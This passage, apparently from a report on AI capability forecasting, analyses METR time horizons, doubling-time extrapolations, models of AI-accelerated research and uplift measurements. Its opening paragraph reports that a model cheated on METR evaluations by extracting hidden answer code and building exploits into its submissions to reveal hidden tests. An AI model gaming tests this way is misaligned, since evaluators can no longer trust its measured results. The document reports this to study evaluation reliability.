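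Cheating has become harder to handle than any of these statistical choices. METR (2026) defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. In the invented example, if 4 of the 10 successes on the longest tasks were reclassified as failures because of cheating, the horizon would fall from 3.9 hours to 3.2. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and human reviewers, but any cheating it misses still counts as success.

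### Clean tasks and messy work

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. METR rejects the common readings that an AI with this horizon can work alone for two hours or do anything a person can do in that time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and tasks of equal length can differ enormously in difficulty for AI. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2.3 hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

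Almost all of METR's tasks involve software, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The human times are for people new to a project, so an employee who already knows it might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

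Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work. He converts ECI scores into time horizons. At 80 percent success, the results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds the gap is widening.

This result is convincing in its direction but less so in its size. The 80 percent threshold is very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. If more than a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague to carry out, no system can reach 80 percent. The gap looks smaller at 50 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of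 two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's new suite. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from timing insiders instead of newcomers. Even so, a horizon on METR's scale overstates the length of real research task that someone can hand to an agent, probably by a factor of ten or more.

High ECI scores have the same limitation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

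### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR has had trouble making tasks as fast as models learn to solve them. It released the expanded suite at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". *You're gonna need a bigger boat* recommends adding tasks of 16 hours to five days, and asks why METR, which has the money, hadn't done so. There are obstacles besides cost: a five-day task takes a skilled person a week, some of those people will fail, and each result adds only one data point.

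MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, avoids part of this problem by using existing programs. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents can recreate programs that would take a person weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from breaking into its own computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent.

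The November suite combines much longer tasks with more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find reinforcement learning much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A steep trend on checkable tasks may therefore be little help in predicting when AI will be able to run a research program.

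METR is also trying a measure that needs no human baseline for each length of task. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours of active work to make an AI training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a test can keep distinguishing stronger models for as long as the script can be made faster. But it covers only one task, again a software task with a result that a computer can measure, and it does not show how either model compares with a person working alone.

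## Extending a capability trend to a date

To turn a capability trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a series to extend, the period of past data to fit, the shape of the curve, and the level that counts as the event. Forecasters usually extend the time horizon, which the AI Futures Project called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Unlike a test score, the time horizon has no maximum. It is also easier to interpret than an ECI score, because people can at least argue about whether an engineer's job is more like a week-long task or a year-long one, while nobody has much intuition about what an ECI of 190 would mean.

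The time horizon also covers skills that companies work especially hard on. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks on the old suite decided a leading model's horizon, and most were cybersecurity exercises and machine learning problems, which OpenAI had openly targeted. With so few tasks, one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Someone who extends this series is forecasting heavily trained skills, and other skills will probably come later.

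### From 12 hours to a year of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

date = starting date + doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ starting horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings, and reaching a year, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.4. At the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, the horizon would reach a work-month after 498 days, in June 2027, and a work-year after 967 days, in September 2028. At the 196-day doubling time for all models since 2019, the dates would be February 2028 and January 2030.

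The newest measurement comes from Kinniment and colleagues' November suite. Faisal reports a result of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days). In the table, this appears as 40 hours in mid-September 2026, the month OpenAI published the model's scores.

| Doubling time | Work-month, from Opus 4.6 | Work-year, from Opus 4.6 | Work-month, from GPT-6 Astra | Work-year, from GPT-6 Astra |
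|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 110 days (November suite) | March 2027 | April 2028 | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | February 2028 | January 2030 | October 2027 | September 2029 |

With a doubling time of 131 days, both starting points give the same months, because growth from 12 hours to 40 in a little over seven months means doubling every 128 days. The agreement is partly luck, since the two horizons come from different task suites and the 40-hour figure is a round number, "about a working week".

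The dates look more precise than they are. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, which at 131 days per doubling puts the work-year between November 2027 and March 2029. METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which alone puts the work-year between April 2028 and May 2029. If the two errors are independent, a rough way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 367 days on the early side (from 322 and 177) and 269 days on the late side (from 154 and 221), so the work-year falls between September 2027 and June 2029.

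Even that range is too narrow, because the two errors aren't independent. If the tasks happened to be ones that Opus 4.6 does unusually well, the starting horizon is too long and the fitted line is too steep, and both errors make the date too early. A better method is to resample the tasks many times, recalculate every model's horizon and the trend each time, and collect the resulting dates.

The projected date depends on how METR counts cheating, which resampling cannot settle. Metavert reports three horizons that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach one work-year in February 2029, March 2028 or July 2027, respectively. METR regards none of the three horizons as robust.

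Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move every date by about five months.

### How much of the past to fit

A long window averages out the noise in individual models, and the trend since 2019 has held through several changes in how developers train them. A short window reflects current methods but depends on a handful of models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR used a few more models and some different tasks and estimated 89 days for models since 2024, while its estimate for the trend since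 2019 had hardly changed.

The case for fitting a trend only to recent data is much stronger if something identifiable changed. Epoch AI found that progress on several capability measures clearly accelerated around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It cautions that these measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration may not be general.

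The same explanation gives a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their compute. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. This is a good argument, but the slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

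Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI also matters for choosing the window. A series that starts with GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, includes this range, which is easy to cross, and so probably exaggerates the pace. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, avoids this problem. From there to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled every 97 days, or every 144 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval. Progress beyond the easy range was therefore still fast, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

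There may have been another break since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the estimate that Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz reports an interval of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

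The estimated growth rate varies widely with the placement of the break in the trend. In public data on models up to April 2026, the ECI rises by 29 points a year after a break at Claude Opus 4.5, but by 67 points a year if the break is one model later, at Opus 4.6. Both estimates depend heavily on one strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which redraws METR's chart for Anthropic, a single jump with the Mythos models plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones, so the difference matters a lot when forecasting the date of a work-year time horizon.

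In early 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project attributes the changes to METR's new suite and the strong results of the latest models. The new estimates, about 122 and 137 days, are close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023 and well above its 89 days for models since 2024. They seem about right for a series with a probable break and few data points after it.

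### Curves that speed up or level off

Lewis's objection to the available scales matters here because the same models' scores rise roughly linearly on the ECI while their time horizons grow exponentially. A forecaster therefore has to justify the curve chosen for each series.

METR fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to the time horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fit much better than the other two. Doubling times have since become shorter, which could mean either continuous acceleration or a single shift to a faster exponential. These two curves look similar over a couple of years, but extending them further gives very different dates.

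There are reasons to expect the trend to accelerate anyway. AI may speed up its own development. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must eventually get shorter if AI is to reach that point. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

Suppose that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T, then n doublings take

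time = 10 × T × (1 − 0.9^n)

The total stays below 10 × T for any n. The dates below are calculated from a starting point of 12 hours in February 2026 and a first doubling of 131 days.

| Horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| Work-year | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| 100 work-years | February 2031 | November 2028 |
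| Unlimited | Never | September 2029 |

The two curves reach a work-month horizon two months apart, well within the measurement error, so current data can hardly distinguish them. Yet the accelerating curve reaches an unlimited horizon in 2029. It also depends little on the starting point. If the horizon in February 2026 had been 12 minutes instead of 12 hours, the steady curve would reach a work-year 25 months later, but the accelerating curve only nine months later. No starting horizon, however short, could delay it past September 2029. This is a serious defect in a forecasting method, because the assumption that doubling times shrink then largely determines the forecast. One remedy is to make the doubling time depend on the horizon already reached, so that an AI with a 12-minute horizon still has slower doublings ahead of it.

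AI 2027's published chart included a faster-than-exponential line that implied an 80 percent horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, as reported in a discussion that began with tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A commenter, β-redex, called this strong evidence against the forecasting model and doubted that any release that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had about twice GPT-5's 50 percent horizon on the same tasks. The criticism was right about that line, but it didn't rule out acceleration in general. The horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though with wide error bars.

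Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP) that he and his colleagues finished the timelines model late in the project, mainly to explain their reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. An error in the model therefore doesn't automatically discredit the scenario, but the model isn't independent support for 2027 either. When the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

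By August 2026 the project's forecasters accepted that people disagree strongly about acceleration and that this can lead to vastly different dates. They gave more weight to a method that extrapolates uplift, partly because its result depends less on assumptions about acceleration.

A trend can also level off. The obvious model for this is a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens. METR rejects it for now because growth in the time horizon shows no sign of slowing. Even if the trend were about to flatten, a fitted logistic curve would be nearly useless. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

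If the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, slower growth in inputs would delay the projected date. For example, if growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. The horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from 131 days to 176. If that slowdown had begun in February 2026, the horizon would reach one work-year in August 2029, eleven months later than on the original trend.

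### Which horizon would replace an engineer

The AI Futures Project's model used an 80 percent time horizon as the requirement for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median for that requirement was three years of work, but he lowered it to one year after Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. No one had measured the requirement itself. After seeing a strong model, he adjusted both the trend and the requirement in ways that made the date earlier. That is reasonable, but it means the same evidence moves the forecast twice.

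Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a year in about autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder after the same update was mid-2028. Most of the difference presumably comes from the forecasting model's assumption that progress will accelerate, so quoting his date as an extrapolation of METR's trend leaves out an important part of the forecast.

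It is unclear what counts as a year-long task. METR wants long tasks to be work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. It doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Much of an engineer's year consists of shorter tasks, so an AI with a horizon of a few weeks might take over most of the year's work. But the engineer also decides what is worth building and remembers why the team abandoned an idea months earlier, and clean, self-contained tasks of any length may not test for that. The AI Futures Project's forecasters doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

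The date depends just as much on the required reliability. For the invented agent whose results had a slope of 0.85, the 99 percent horizon is less than 1/200 of the 50 percent horizon. If the slope stays the same, the agent reaches 99 percent reliability at a given task length 7.8 horizon doublings after it reaches 50 percent, which is 2.8 years later at 131 days per doubling. METR expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend but doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. An employer may not need 99 percent reliability if it can easily check the AI's work, but may need more if it can't.

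A forecaster also has to allow for the difference between test tasks and work inside a company. If horizons on real research tasks are a tenth as long as on test tasks, every forecast date moves later by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues for a much larger correction. His reconstruction gives the public frontier an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work. Closing that gap at the same doubling rate would take two and a half years. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If this continues, the delay will grow over time, so adding a fixed one isn't enough. Four months is a short period, though, and impossible requests may again distort the 80 percent level.

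### Revenue as the series

Customers pay for AI that is useful in their own messy work, so revenue avoids some of the problems of test tasks. By early 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue (roughly a recent month's revenue times twelve) had passed $10 billion after growing tenfold a year. Its coding agent, Claude Code, reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after release.

The simplest extrapolation extends this growth until revenue reaches a level that would indicate an Automated Coder. Suppose that level is $1 trillion a year. Starting from $10 billion in February 2026, revenue would reach it in February 2028 if it grew tenfold a year, in December 2028 if it grew fivefold and in spring 2030 if it grew threefold. The AI Futures Project uses a more careful version that ties revenue to capability. It finds that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points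 on the ECI, so a hundredfold increase would need another 30 points. The revenue forecast therefore depends on how fast the ECI rises.

The $1 trillion figure is a guess, and probably harder to judge than the time horizon threshold. Tenfold annual growth also can't last long, because it would take a company from $10 billion to $10 trillion, about a twelfth of today's world output, in three years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters already assume that current growth is only fivefold to sevenfold.

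Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to capability. It rises when a company moves chips from research to serving customers, and it may fall when a competitor cuts prices. If demand grows faster than the supply of chips, the supply limits revenue. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers earns nothing from it directly, so the Automated Coder could exist for months before it affected sales. Revenue is better evidence of how useful AI already is than of when a particular capability will first appear.

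In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizon, revenue and uplift, gave him basically the same date for an Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters for all three before calculating the dates, which is better than adjusting them to agree, but his general sense of how close the milestone is could easily have influenced every guess.

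### Testing the method on hidden data

Backtesting means choosing a past date, hiding everything after it, making the forecast from what remains, and comparing the result with what happened. To hide the last two years of data before Opus 4.6, a forecaster would stop in February 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the horizon had been growing about threefold a year. Nearly three years of such growth gives

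3.5 minutes × 3^2.9 ≈ 85 minutes

METR measured a 12-hour horizon, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is nearly four times the forecast. The same trend would have put a 12-hour horizon in January 2028, almost two years late. A correct forecast required a doubling time of about 138 days, but the data up to then suggested about 230.

A forecast made in advance is a better test, since nobody can adjust it afterwards. In January 2026, Cotra predicted what the longest 50 percent horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by November the estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, which matched her 80th percentile with a month left in the year. The 131-day trend would have given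 about 41 hours at the end of December, and the 89-day trend over 110. The 131-day trend, which starts in 2023, has therefore been the most accurate so far, though comparisons between different task suites call for caution.

One successful test is not enough to choose a window, so a forecaster should repeat the test from several cut-off dates, applying the same rule each time, such as "fit an exponential to the last two years". If the rule gives 80 percent intervals, about four in five of them should contain the later measurement. If fewer do, the forecaster should make the intervals wider than the fitting software reports.

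Backtests of the time horizon make the method look more reliable than it was. METR introduced the measure in 2025, so nobody could have extended the trend in early 2024, and people now test this series partly because it turned out to follow a neat trend. The tests also overlap, so their errors are not independent. Every cut-off shortly before the 2024 acceleration produces a forecast that is too late, all because of that same acceleration.

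### Breaks in the trend

A curve fitted to the time horizon in February 2024 could not have shown that reasoning models were about to change the trend's slope. Statistical software assumes that the trend continues when it estimates the scatter around it, so the error bars leave out the most important source of error, a change in the trend itself. The cause of such a change, such as a new training method, a chip shortage or a law, usually isn't recorded in the data series.

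Even after a trend breaks, evidence of the change builds up slowly. If the doubling time falls from 196 days to 131, the horizon a year later is 1.9 times what the old trend predicts. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the point estimate. The gap between the two trends would take about 16 months to grow that large, and by then the horizon would be about 13 times longer than at the break. Measurements of several models can reveal the change sooner, but only if their errors don't all come from the same few long tasks.

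A forecaster can allow for this by assigning probabilities to a break in the trend. Suppose they give the 131-day trend a 60 percent chance of continuing, a faster 89-day trend 20 percent, and a slower 196-day trend 20 percent. Starting from Opus 4.6, the median date for a work-year is still September 2028, but November 2027 and January 2030 each have a one in five chance, before accounting for measurement error. The forecaster has to base these probabilities on evidence about chips, training methods and AI's effect on research, because the fitted curve doesn't show how likely a break is.

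## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

AI itself could cause such a break. Extrapolating a trend assumes that the inputs behind past progress, mostly compute and researchers, will keep growing as they did. Once AI does part of the research, progress also depends on how good AI already is, so past growth becomes a poor guide. Fitting only recent data doesn't fix this, since AI may help much more next year than it does now. Accounting for this feedback requires a model of how research improves AI.

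### The growth law

Many of these models adapt an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is the amount of research, then

increase in A per year = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The exponent λ describes the return to doing more research at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of their work overlaps. The exponent β describes how much harder new improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

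growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

If the amount of research R is fixed, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. The rate stays steady only if R keeps growing, and it then equals λ/β times the growth rate of R. Other industries fit this pattern. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and doubling A doubles the research the same chips can do. R then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

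For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.25, or 19 percent, so the next doubling takes 16 percent less time. If the first doubling takes six months, A becomes infinite under the equation after about 38 months. That is impossible in reality, so the equation must stop holding before then, but several very fast doublings could come first. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

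Automating AI research is therefore not enough to cause runaway growth. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", but his argument left out β. Nobody knows the value of β for frontier AI. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated λ/β for several kinds of software and got values below 1 for chess programs and above 1 for image recognition.

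*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, tests the condition with the ECI. For AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Using the speed-ups that AI engineers report, the paper estimates that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15 percent to a factor of 4. The paper calls its calculation rough and adds that the gain per point has been rising. Even below 15 percent, AI can speed up progress a lot on top of the continuing growth in staff and compute.

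### Research labor and experiment compute

The growth law treats research as a single input, but a researcher with a new idea has to test it, usually by training models. Research labor and experiment compute are joint inputs, and AI directly multiplies only the labor. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is labor and E is experiment compute, both set to 1 today. The number ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). The table shows how R changes if AI multiplies labor while experiment compute stays fixed.

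| Elasticity of substitution | R with 10 times the labor | R with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (strict complements) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.6 (good substitutes) | 4.6 | No limit |

In the top row, scarce compute cancels the whole benefit of AI labor, while in the bottom row it only reduces that benefit. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who both worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic model gave about 2.6. A second version, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave roughly zero. So the same data support either row, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

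People who expect a hard compute bottleneck think that many ideas can only be shown to work at large scale. Their opponents point out that better researchers waste less compute because they choose more promising experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. Data from four companies over about ten years can't settle this disagreement, particularly since AI labor hardly existed during that time.

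Labor can be a bottleneck as well. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. AI systems that do research also need chips, which a company could otherwise use to run experiments or serve customers.

### Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model divides both AI research and the wider economy into many tasks, which AI takes over gradually as effective compute rises. People move to the remaining tasks, which hold progress back until AI can do them too. As AI becomes more valuable, companies also invest more in chips and research. Davidson used the model mainly to estimate the time between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. The model is valuable because it includes money and hardware in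 the feedback loop, whereas many later models treat them as given.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, looks more closely at a single leading company. It simulates the company's research in a loop:

1. The effective compute of the company's best model determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Research taste means skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
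2. Coding labor, from people and AI together, combines with experiment compute to give the number of experiments the company can run. The two are imperfect substitutes, so more coding has a diminishing effect.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The resulting research raises algorithmic efficiency, by less and less for the same effort as ideas get harder to find.
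5. Higher efficiency and more training compute produce the next model, and the loop starts again.

Automating coding starts the acceleration, but after the Automated Coder (AC) arrives, experiment compute mainly limits how many experiments the company can run. Further acceleration then depends mostly on research taste. The model therefore has a separate milestone for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must both program experiments and choose them well.

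The August 2026 version also simulates training runs. Earlier versions let a company benefit from a better algorithm immediately, but in reality it has to train a new model first. Lifland and colleagues report that this change reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff.

The forecasters don't know the parameters' values, so each of them gives a distribution for every parameter and runs the simulation many times. The resulting dates depend heavily on whose distributions are used. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model. In August, after adjusting for considerations outside it, Kokotajlo put the 10th and 90th percentiles for an Automated Coder at January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland put them at June 2027 and October 2070.

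### A forecast from three numbers

The most important parameter is the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The forecasters now prefer to set it with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They also published a simpler version that skips the simulation. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1:

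months to AC = doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Each of the other rows changes one of these numbers.

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
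|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift required is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The requirement matters least, which is another advantage of using uplift rather than the time horizon. The full model's median requirement is 32, and the forecasters lowered it to 20 because AI can also do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people would. The present uplift matters much more, but measurements of it differ by a factor of more than ten, even though it should be the easiest of the three to know because it concerns today's engineers.

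### Measuring uplift

The most careful measurements come from METR's trials, in which METR randomly allows or forbids AI on each task and compares the times. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84, though they thought it was making them faster. A follow-up published in February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR considers that too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a trial where they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

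Staff surveys give far higher numbers. In April 2026, the geometric mean of answers at Anthropic was 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put the average speed-up from the best internal model at about 12. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. The developers in the 2025 trial, for example, gave poorly calibrated answers.

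People may also overstate the uplift from AI by counting all the time saved on work they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher can use AI to build a tool in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but without AI they might not have thought the tool was worth a week. An uplift estimate used for forecasting should measure how much faster the valuable work gets done.

The trend in surveys may be more reliable than their level. If staff always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same proportion, the error doesn't affect its doubling time. An increase in uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means that uplift minus 1 doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. The April model was well above Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because other forecasters he respects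 thought growth was slower.

OpenAI's figure of 46 percent success on two-to-four-hour research tasks comes from actual work, and success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. If the two-to-four-hour tasks were typical of all research, and agents gave no help on the ones they failed, people would do 54 percent of the work, an uplift of about 1.9. Time spent writing instructions and checking results would reduce the uplift, while failed attempts that were still partly useful would raise it. The uneven success rates matter more for the forecast, because the tasks AI can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

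Measures of activity are easier to collect but less informative. In September, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this ratio measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also expects overall progress to rise less than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

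### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress itself, to which uplift is only an input. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and it took no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that donations fund METR, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

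The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate without the newest of the unreleased models was about 1.7.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors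 do. METR's team wasn't unanimous about its overall judgement that the pace had doubled.

METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but this figure is a guess based largely on redacted evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other explanations are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff didn't agree on AI's share. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. One would expect AI to speed up research in this way if the research had been short of labor.

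The timing is also uncertain. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently, which would make the present acceleration steeper than a single straight line suggests. But dprkay also lists two other possible explanations. One is ordinary noise, and the other is that people design benchmarks in response to the latest models, which could push scores towards straight lines.

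### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

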